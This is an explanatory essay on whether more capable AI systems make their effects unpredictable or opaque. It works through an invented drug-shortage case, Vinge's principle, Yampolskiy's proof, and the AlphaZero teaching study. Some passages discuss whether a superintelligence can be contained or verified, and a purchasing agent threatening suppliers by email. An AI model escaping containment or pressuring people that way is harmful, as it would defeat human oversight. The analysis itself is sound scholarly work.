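# Does greater AI capability make its effects opaque and unpredictable to people?

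## What it means for an AI system's effects to be opaque or unpredictable

An AI system's effects are unpredictable when people cannot say beforehand what will happen, and opaque when they cannot find out afterwards why it happened. Both problems are older than AI, but they matter more now that companies hand work to agents, AI systems that take actions over many steps, using tools or messages, with limited human direction. Several writers argue that as these systems become more capable (better at achieving goals across a range of tasks), their effects will spread through markets, supply chains and information networks in ways that nobody can foresee or reconstruct. Whether they are right depends largely on which failure of knowledge they mean, and a small invented case can show how these failures differ.

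A drug wholesaler's AI purchasing agent cancels a standing order for an antibiotic. The manufacturer's AI scheduling agent then gives the production slot to another product. Two rival wholesalers' AI agents respond to the reduced supply by buying early and in bulk. Three weeks after the cancellation, a clinic that orders week by week runs out of the antibiotic. Nobody at any of the firms wanted this, and no person approved any of the steps.

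One can ask four things about the shortage:

1. Could anyone have foreseen the step, namely that the purchasing agent would cancel the order?
2. Could anyone have foreseen the result, the empty shelf at the clinic?
3. Can anyone trace the causes afterwards, that is, reconstruct which actions led to the shortage and how?
4. Does anyone know why the model inside the purchasing agent chose to cancel, when it could have haggled or waited?

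People may be able to predict an AI agent's action without foreseeing its effects, or foresee an effect without knowing which agent will cause it. Suppose the wholesaler's manager had told the agent to cancel any order whose price rose by a tenth, and knew that a price rise was coming. The manager could predict the cancellation with near certainty and still not foresee the shortage, which depended on stocks at firms whose books the manager had never seen. An analyst who knows that a single factory makes the drug and that everyone holds little stock might say with some confidence that small clinics will run short this winter, but have no idea which wholesaler's agent will set off the shortage.

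People can also trace an AI system's effects without understanding the model, or understand the model without being able to trace its effects. If every firm keeps dated logs of what its agents did and hands them over, an investigator might work back from the empty shelf to the cancelled order in an afternoon and still not know why the model cancelled it. If the purchasing agent is instead a ten-line formula, everyone knows why it cancelled. But if the rival wholesalers have deleted their logs, nobody can tell whether the cancellation caused the shortage or the rivals' hoarding would have caused it anyway.

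That last worry shows why a dated list of events is not enough to trace an effect. The investigator also has to judge what would have happened without the cancellation. If a flu forecast was about to set off the early buying anyway, the cancelled order contributed little, even though it came first. Tracing therefore requires some knowledge of how the agents behave, but not of their inner workings. An investigator can sometimes learn how they behave by running them again on altered inputs.

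In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even when its goals are known. He considers this related to unexplainability but distinct from it. He also acknowledges that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. For example, a manager who can't predict which order an AI agent will cancel next may know that it cancels about one in fifty, which is enough for many business purposes.

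### Opaque to whom, with what records, and by when

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque relative to an agent X (an observer, usually a person) at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements". These are roughly the parts that bear on whether X has good reason to accept the process's output. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) likewise treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system.

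The clinic case shows why the observer and the deadline both matter. The shortage is opaque to the clinic's pharmacist on the morning the shelf is empty, but two months later it may be quite transparent to a regulator who can demand everyone's logs, even though the chain of events hasn't changed. For effects that pass through several firms, it helps to add a third variable, the records the observer can get, because the regulator's advantage over the pharmacist is mostly access to records. A claim that the shortage was opaque is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an observer, a set of records and a deadline.

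Humphreys' standard is very demanding because hardly anyone knows "all" the relevant elements of any process, even the work of a purchasing department run by people. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that scholars recognised this kind of opacity in natural, psychological and social processes long before AI, and for centuries used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they could not. Anyone arguing that AI makes effects opaque therefore needs to compare them with the effects of human systems. Human supply chains also produce puzzling shortages, so the argument has to be that capable AI makes such shortages harder to explain. A more usable standard than Humphreys' is whether the observer can find out why the event happened, in enough detail for the purpose at hand.

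The purpose matters because different people need different elements. Humphreys' example is a mathematical proof, in which one reader considers a step essential to the justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies this idea to machine learning. Developers usually have access to a model's learned parameters, the numbers that training has set, but for many people a list of those numbers would be the wrong kind of explanation. The pharmacist wants to know which firm to ring. An engineer at the wholesaler wants to know which feature of the order led the model towards cancelling it, and could still be looking for that answer long after the pharmacist has hers.

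More effort would remove some of this ignorance, but perhaps not all of it. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. He gives little weight to the reply that a person could in principle work through the same steps by hand. A weather model is useless for prediction if it takes longer to run than the weather takes to arrive. But he concedes that a new mathematical technique that solved the equations directly would remove the opacity, so even essential opacity depends on the methods people have at the time.

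Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity in AI. A system is opaque *in practice* when a competent person could understand it in theory but it has too many connections to work through, or when developers retrain it every few weeks and each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque *in principle* when no human can understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that people can identify. They also count a system as opaque in principle if it can rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was in operation. That example seems misclassified, because an investigator could look up the code if the system had saved every version. The mistake matters because people may stop investigating if they think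 the answer is unknowable in principle, when the only obstacle is a missing record.

A second way to sort cases is by the source of the opacity. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, studied systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores, and identified three forms of opacity. The first comes from deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the second from technical illiteracy, and the third from the characteristics and scale of machine learning algorithms. All three could hide the cause of the clinic's shortage. The manufacturer might refuse to release its logs, or it might release them to a pharmacist who cannot read them. Even an expert who received everything might face several million messages exchanged by agents whose models contain billions of parameters.

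Digressions&Impressions' *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* follows Burrell in matching the remedy to the kind of opacity. A court order deals with the manufacturer's refusal and hiring an engineer deals with the unreadable logs, but neither helps much with scale. Müller would call the refusal "shallow" opacity, as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided" but could find out the reasons if it wished. He reserves "deep" opacity for cases that even an expert's best efforts could not clear up. The argument that greater capability causes opacity has to concern Burrell's scale or Müller's deep cases, because a more capable model makes it no harder for a manufacturer to answer requests for information.

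Philosophers disagree about how much opacity is due to the observer. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from human limitations. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* also rejects human limits as the explanation, but attributes the opacity of simulations to developers' neglect of good software engineering. If that diagnosis carries over to AI agents, much of the opacity that seems to come from greater intelligence is due to careless engineering.

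Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) claims that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output *in real time*. This is compatible with thinking that a patient investigator could explain a particular output a month later. For the clinic, an explanation that late could help prevent the next shortage, but not the one that had already happened.

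### Capability and what comes with it

The worry that people will understand a machine too late goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may be able to comprehend any machine "sooner or later", but warned that later could mean long after the machine has finished its task. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, attributed the problem to intelligence itself. In a 1983 magazine piece (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry), he predicted that people would soon create minds greater than their own and that the world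 would then "pass far beyond our understanding". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not imagine.

The bottle factory and the wall are different problems. The factory outruns its owner because it works quickly and nobody is checking, not because it is clever. Wiener says that machines can outstrip people at a task without exceeding their intelligence. He had the other worry too, noting that checkers programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and practice, with tactics that nobody had foreseen. Vinge makes the same distinction, using "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that merely runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of thinking, and he doubts that speed alone could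 produce it, any more than a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would add up to a human insight.

More capable AI systems also tend to be faster, run in many copies, and act without a person's approval. Firms also tend to connect them to other systems, so their actions reach further and arrive sooner. Any one of these four factors could have emptied the clinic's shelf by itself. A crude rule that cancels orders within a second of a price change would leave no one time to object. If fifty wholesalers rented the same mediocre agent, all fifty might cancel on the same Monday. A slow agent with no copies could still do harm in a market where every other firm's agent responds to its orders.

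Autonomy is the easiest of these to confuse with opacity. Wood and Rebera describe a system that flags possible threats for security staff and, for reasons nobody can see, flags an unarmed person. If a human reviews the footage, the mistake stops there. If the same system is part of a weapon that selects and engages its own targets, the mistake may kill someone. The model is equally opaque in both settings, but only in the first does a person check its output before it can cause harm.

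Although these factors are separate, greater capability may still increase opacity by leading people to trust the system more. A manager who has watched the purchasing agent make good decisions for a year will probably stop reviewing its cancellations, but the manager could decide to keep reviewing them. A policy of reviewing every large cancellation might fix most of the problem if capability increases opacity only by encouraging people to stop checking, but it would be of little use if capability directly made chains untraceable.

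### The argument, step by step

Stated in full, the argument that greater capability makes AI's effects opaque goes like this:

1. Capable AI systems take steps that people cannot foresee.
2. Many such systems act on one another in networks, such as markets and supply chains.
3. The causal chains that result exceed people's ability to trace them.
4. So the effects of AI become more opaque as capability grows.

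The first premise rests on Vinge's principle, the claim that people cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than them will do. The third premise is most plausible where the parts of a network are tightly coupled, meaning that their connections are so direct and fast that trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

The three premises are independent. Capable systems might surprise everyone and yet work in isolation, one to a firm, under a supervisor. Agents with little capability can still form a dense network. Investigators can fail to trace a chain of events even if each step was routine and foreseeable, simply because it has ten thousand steps and half the firms kept no logs. Evidence for one premise is therefore not evidence for the others, so showing that a model's behaviour surprised its developers supports only the first.

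The conclusion also does not follow from the first premise alone, because that premise is about predicting effects and the conclusion is about explaining them afterward. The purchasing agent's cancellation may have surprised everyone at the wholesaler on Monday, but a look at the price list on Tuesday may have explained it.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the chains are beyond what people can trace. The claim that this gets worse "as capability grows" needs two more assumptions. The first is that capability itself lengthens or tangles the chains, rather than the speed, copies, autonomy or connections that came with it. The second is that the means of tracing do not improve at the same rate. That is far from obvious, since an investigator who has to read several million messages may have a capable AI system to read them with.

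## The argument that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one

The claim that capable AI systems take steps people cannot foresee rests largely on an argument about chess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play at least as well by making the same moves. Almost nobody plays that well, so almost nobody can predict every move. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, states the general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

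Vinge came to the idea as a novelist. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of trying to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Deep Blue's programmers met the same limit when they set out to build a program that played chess better than they did. They knew that it would try to win, but they gave up the ability to predict its moves. A wholesaler that buys an AI purchasing agent because it buys better than the staff similarly gives up some ability to predict what it will buy.

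The principle fails where people already know the best play. A person who knows basic tic-tac-toe strategy can draw against any opponent and can usually predict what a perfect opponent will do. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* therefore limits the claim to "rich" problems, where more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Arbital's *real is rich* proposes that almost all real-world problems are rich, because most things in the world affect many others. Even chess becomes rich in a new way when the opponent is a person in a room, because a player could also annoy, drug or bribe them. The purchasing agent's job looks narrow if it can only order and cancel. If it can also send emails, it can haggle, threaten to leave, or offer to swap delivery dates with a rival, and nobody has a complete list of its other options.

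### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the claim and shows that the assumption cannot be true:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Making the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
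4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The contradiction appears only if "accurately predict" means predicting every decision. Suppose Deep Blue makes forty moves in a game and a spectator foresees thirty-eight of them. The spectator is still not as good a player as Deep Blue, because the two missed moves may be the ones that won the game. A person could therefore be right 95% of the time without contradicting the proof. Yampolskiy partly accepts this. He grants that statistical forecasts can beat chance, but adds that there is a general limit on how good they can get. The proof only rules out perfect prediction.

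The principle's defenders can point to the two missed moves. A stronger player gains no advantage from moves that a weaker player would also have made, so its advantage must lie in the others. A forecaster who predicts by asking "what would I do here?" will get those moves wrong. The wholesaler's manager might foresee nineteen of every twenty orders and miss the twentieth, which is the kind of decision she bought the agent to make. A high rate of correct predictions is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, but this falls well short of showing that people cannot predict capable systems.

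There is a second gap between predicting a decision and being as smart as whatever made it. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue can set up the same position, run the program and read off the move. In a sense this person can now play as well as Deep Blue, but their own chess hasn't improved. The Arbital entry allows for this case by saying that people cannot predict the moves "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof needs the same qualification but lacks it. With the qualification, the conclusion covers only unaided people, and a firm can use machine aid to find out what its AI agent will do. The wholesaler could run a copy of the purchasing agent on next month's likely prices before letting the agent place real orders.

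A copy has limits too. It predicts the purchasing agent's choices exactly only if it receives the same inputs, and some of those will be messages that other firms' agents have not yet sent. If the agent's choices are partly random, running the copy many times will show how often the agent cancels but not whether it will cancel on Monday. The wholesaler can therefore use a copy to learn how the agent would respond to a given situation, but not which situations will arise. That uncertainty comes from the market and would exist even if the agent were much less capable.

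Time can also substitute for ability. A reader commenting below Arbital's entry asks whether a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. The reader concedes that this would take unfeasibly long, but suggests that if people could do it with enough time, the principle holds only under a time limit. Forecasting has such a limit because a forecast must be finished before the event, which is impossible in Humphreys' example of a weather model that runs slower than the weather. The limit matters much less for explanation, because an investigator can study a move long after it was played.

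The proof covers only prediction. People may still understand steps they could not have predicted, just as a chess puzzle that takes an hour to solve may take a minute to check. Showing that nobody can explain the effects would require a further claim about what people can understand once they see the steps.

The proof gives only a threshold: once a system is smarter than every person, nobody can predict all of its decisions. It does not show that prediction gets harder as systems get more capable. Yampolskiy suggests a rule of thumb for such a gradual increase, in which surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. He proposes measuring surprise by how far an observer's beliefs shift on seeing what the system does. The rule could be tested, but he does not derive it from the proof or offer measurements to support it.

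### Plans that nobody imagined and plans that nobody would recognise

The further claim comes from the idea of cognitive uncontainability. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot effectively imagine or search all its options there. Arbital argues that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, because of Vinge's principle. If people could survey all the options, they could pick the best ones as well as the agent does.

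However, an agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches a part of the space of strategies that humans have trouble exploring, so its strategies could still surprise everyone. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. If so, such anecdotes are poor evidence that capability causes the surprise. The cause may instead be how the AI differs from people, which can make it hard to predict at any level of ability.

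Cognitive uncontainability is *strong* when the agent relies on facts that people do not know, so that they would not recognise its plan as workable even if they saw it. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They would understand a plan to bring in cool water from the river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability*, a fuller version of the entry set in the tenth century, explains that the person does not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor, so even an exact blueprint would give them no reason to expect cold air.

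The two forms differ greatly in how well people can understand an action afterwards. Suppose the purchasing agent cancelled the antibiotic because the stock in the wholesaler's cold store was about to exceed its insurance limit, and the antibiotic was the least profitable item there. No manager had thought about the insurance, but any manager who reads the log will immediately see why the cancellation made sense. This is ordinary uncontainability, in which people don't foresee an action but can understand it once they investigate.

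Now suppose the log shows that the agent cancelled the antibiotic and moved a delivery of bandages from Tuesday to Thursday, after which the manufacturer cut its prices by a fifth. The plan worked because of a quirk in the manufacturer's scheduling agent that no person has ever noticed. The manager can read every line of the log and still not know why the price fell. The step remains puzzling after the event because the agent used information that people lack. Only this strong form of the argument supports the move from steps people can't foresee to effects that stay opaque in hindsight. If people lack only imagination, each step becomes clear on inspection, and any remaining opacity must have another source, such as missing logs or the number of steps.

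Even the strong form supports less than it seems to, because by definition it concerns only whether people would recognise a plan *in advance* and *without being told further background facts*. People can learn such facts. The tenth-century householder could have a physics lesson, or could switch the air conditioner on and off a few times. After a day of this, the householder would be quite sure that the box was cooling the room but still have no idea how. An investigator at the wholesaler could similarly rerun the agents with the bandages back on Tuesday. If the price stays high, the bandages mattered. Under strong uncontainability, it is harder to tell how a plan works than to tell which action had the effect, and a regulator may need to know only which action it was.

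The effects would stay opaque despite people's best efforts only if people could not learn the missing facts even from a patient teacher. LessWrong's entry leaves open whether a superintelligence might have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The entry does not count it as understanding if a person merely follows written rules to simulate a mind that does understand.

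Those who expect strong uncontainability point to rich, only partly understood domains, especially human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. They also argue that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, and they see little reason why the present generation should be the first to know all the rules. Those who doubt it reply that some domains are well understood, and that nobody expects even a superintelligence to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. They also take the lack of any sign of other civilisations in the universe, known as the Fermi paradox, as weak evidence that even very advanced agents cannot do such things as travel faster than light.

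The historical argument supports lasting opacity less than it first appears to. People in the twentieth century had roughly the same brains as people in the tenth, but they knew more. A tenth-century child brought up in the twentieth century would presumably have understood air conditioners as well as anyone. The comparison supports the idea that a more advanced agent's plans may look senseless at first, but it also suggests that teaching can close the gap. Markets are probably closer to psychology than to chemistry in this respect, because they depend on what people and other firms' agents will do. The bandage case is therefore plausible, but it is an example of people missing a fact.

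### What the theory of computation adds

Yampolskiy also cites mathematical theorems about the limits of prediction, which would be a firmer foundation than analogies with air conditioners. The most basic is Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which shows that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2021, used this to argue that no procedure can reliably keep a superintelligence from doing harm. The core of their proof is short:

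1. Suppose there is a harm-checker, a procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out, in finite time, whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets round to it.
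4. So by applying the harm-checker to the new program, one could find out whether T halts on I. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the harm-checker cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that containment, defined as letting a program run only when it is harmless, is not computable.

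Rice's theorem extends the same argument to properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. One such property is accepting exactly one password. If some programs have a given property of this kind and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Let *q* be a function that has the property, and assume that a program which never produces any output lacks it. (If it has the property, swap the roles.) For any program *x* and input *w*, one can build a machine that first runs *x* on *w* and, once that finishes, computes *q* on the machine's own input. If *x* halts on *w*, the machine computes *q* and so has the property. If *x* runs forever, the machine never outputs anything and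 so lacks it. A procedure that could detect the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues treat "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as properties of this kind, which is disputable. Rice's theorem does not cover every fact about a program, such as its number of lines, and whether a program is harmful or moral may not depend only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) built a separate formalism for such traits and found that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has one. He concludes that deciding whether a machine is intelligent, contained or moral is not necessarily logically impossible.

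Some processes are what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to go through all million steps. A person can predict such a process only by simulating it faster than it runs. This obstacle may apply only to the details. Yampolskiy reports work by Israeli and Goldenfeld in which the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible processes turned out to be predictable.

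These results would support the argument that opacity grows with capability only if they applied more strongly to capable systems than to simple ones, and they don't. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. The busy beaver with five working states takes 47,176,870 steps to stop, and the six-state record at the time they wrote took more than 10<sup>36534</sup>. No general procedure can decide which machines are busy beavers, although each one is far simpler than the software in a phone. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine", so the halting problem applies to him as well. If the wholesaler replaced its AI agent with a clerk who followed a sufficiently general rulebook, the theorems would apply to the purchasing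 department just as they did before.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They note that people use billions of programs every day without proof that these won't cause a disaster, and are confident for all practical purposes that they won't. They think it is not obvious whether such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and they accept that computability theory cannot answer the question. Their argument is instead about usefulness. Engineers can prove things about programs when they severely restrict the programs and their inputs, as they do in train scheduling. But a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change, they argue, would have to take in the state of the world, so it could not operate under those restrictions.

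That does connect opacity to capability, or at least to generality, but as an engineering trade-off rather than a theorem. Developers may also be able to reduce the trade-off. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. But they point out that developers can build models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and can require that the model always stops. They do not show that systems built this way could match today's most capable ones. Their argument does show the limit of the theorem, which rules out only a single checker that works for every program. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, likewise accepts that people can fully verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source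 code.

The theorems are even less of an obstacle when a question has a deadline. There may be no general method for determining whether a purchasing agent will ever cancel an order. But we can determine whether it will cancel within its next ten thousand steps, given particular inputs, by running a copy for that many steps, though this may take a lot of computation. Businesses mostly ask questions with a time limit like this.

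The theorems also have little bearing on hindsight. Once a program has stopped, the question of whether it will stop is settled. If the firm has saved the program, its inputs and any random numbers it used, an investigator can replay even an irreducible process exactly. A milder form of the difficulty returns when the investigator asks whether the clinic would have run out of antibiotics without the cancellation, because rerunning events without it also requires simulating the other firms' agents. This is laborious, and the results are only as good as the simulation. But it would be equally laborious if all the agents were ten-line formulas that interacted irreducibly.

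### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

How well people can understand a stronger player's decisions after seeing them is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its neural network had nonetheless developed representations corresponding to many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

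They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in its training. In each position they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with inferior lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, built from as few components as possible, along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every move. They treated each direction they found as a candidate concept.

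Most candidates were of no use for teaching. Some were already familiar, and others applied to only one position. The researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in the relevant positions. They kept a concept if the earlier version learned from examples and then did better on new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

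The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any name or verbal explanation for the idea behind them. Finally, each tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

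| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what learning such an idea involves. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move given the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop two squares further, to g5, and retreats it to e3 when a black pawn attacks it from h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences of Black's king. A few moves later White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original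 square. Few people would have foreseen the move to g5, but anyone who plays chess reasonably well can follow the explanation. In Arbital's terms, this looks much more like a plan nobody imagined than one nobody could recognise.

The result also bears directly on Vinge's principle, because the final puzzles tested prediction. After studying about a dozen examples, people predicted almost half of a stronger player's moves in positions where its thinking differed from theirs, but these people were among the strongest human players alive.

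Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its limits are considerable. It had four participants. There was no untaught group, so we can't tell how much practice alone would have helped. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves, although the researchers think world champions already do this. A player might also learn to find AlphaZero's moves without being able to state the idea behind them, since the researchers admit that it is not immediately clear what the positions illustrating one of their concepts have in common.

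The filters make it impossible to say how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The study tested only concepts that a weaker program had already learned, so the sample favored concepts that can be taught. The other 97.6% are not necessarily beyond human understanding, since people already knew many of them.

Chess also makes it easier to understand afterward what a program did. The rules are fixed, the record of the game is complete, and the researchers could experiment on the program itself. Whoever investigates the clinic's shortage may have only a partial log, and the wholesaler may have since replaced the model. If people had failed to learn from AlphaZero even under these conditions, the case for strong uncontainability would have been much better. Their success is weaker evidence against it, because it may depend on the conditions.

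Other work on chess is less encouraging about models' inner workings. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its strong play. This suggests that the model chooses its moves in ways that do not match human concepts well. People may still be able to explain the moves, as they can with AlphaZero's bishop. And since the model plays at grandmaster level, it does not seem that a model has to be smarter than the best human players to work in ways unfamiliar to people.

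## The reply that results stay predictable when the steps are not

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could kill everyone, argue that people can predict an AI's results without being able to predict its steps. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they give the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than they do. They could not predict its moves, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. As AI systems that act in the world get smarter, they expect the systems' exact actions to become harder to predict, but their success in achieving their goals to become easier to predict.

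Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's steps but surer of the result. It is compatible with Vinge's principle, which concerns only the steps. The manager of the drug wholesaler may not know which orders the purchasing agent will cancel next month but still be confident that the firm will pay less for its stock.

Vinge had gone further, describing the future beyond superhuman intelligence as a wall that nobody could see through. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to this in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a set of comments that the economist Robin Hanson collected in 1998. Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim, since it means that people cannot know anything about that future, not just that they don't. If that were true, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make the future go well, because nobody could anticipate the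 consequences of their actions.

Bostrom thought people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do. It would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, people could predict some of their behavior with economic reasoning. He also suggested that people might forecast the future from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, because its technology would let it make the world fit those values. On this view the future has a small number of possible "tracks", each ending in the state that best satisfies one set of values. He conceded that someone could know the values and still not know what the world would look like, because it might be very hard to work out, for instance, which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure.

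In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the view that human minds could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than in the past. That milder claim is compatible with everything Bostrom predicted. Vinge also suggested that people might prefer unpredictable machinery for some critical jobs. He thought that if a system has to be extremely large and complex, one that behaves more like an animal may be more reliable than one that engineers have specified step by step, and people have trusted animals with their lives before. A shepherd, for example, can rely on her dog to pen the sheep without knowing which way it will run next.

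### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

Chess has a formula for predicting results without predicting moves. Each player has an Elo rating, a number that rises with good results and falls with bad ones. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 10<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

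| Rating lead | Ratio of the two players' expected scores | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 200 | about 3 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

The formula contains no information about moves. As the lead grows, the weaker player presumably gets worse at guessing the stronger one's moves, but the forecast of the result becomes more certain.

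However, the certainty comes from the gap in skill between the players, not from how good either one is. When Stockfish plays a copy of itself, neither side has a lead and the expected score is 0.50, although both players are superhuman. If three wholesalers have equally excellent purchasing agents and there is only enough antibiotic for one, knowing that the agents are excellent does not help anyone predict which wholesaler will get it. The claim that smarter systems have more predictable results therefore fits a single system that outclasses all its opponents much better than it fits a market of well-matched ones.

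Elo ratings also come from past games, and someone who forecasts a Stockfish win is relying on thousands of them, all played under the same rules. A new kind of system acting in the world for the first time has no comparable record, so an observer has to judge the size of its lead in some other way.

The moves of a chess game completely determine its result, so it may seem puzzling that anyone can be sure of the result without being sure of the moves. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the rules fix every possible game, but neither people nor Stockfish can work out all of the consequences. A player's beliefs about who will win therefore depend both on her guesses about each move and on her knowledge that Stockfish can calculate more of the consequences than she can and uses those calculations to win.

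A chess player could face either Stockfish or a machine that picks moves at random, using the probabilities she assigns to Stockfish's moves. If she gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, the machine plays each with that probability. Her forecast of the next move is then the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Stockfish and to beat the machine easily. If two such machines play each other, her uncertainty about their moves makes her uncertain about the result too, because neither machine does anything to recover from a bad position.

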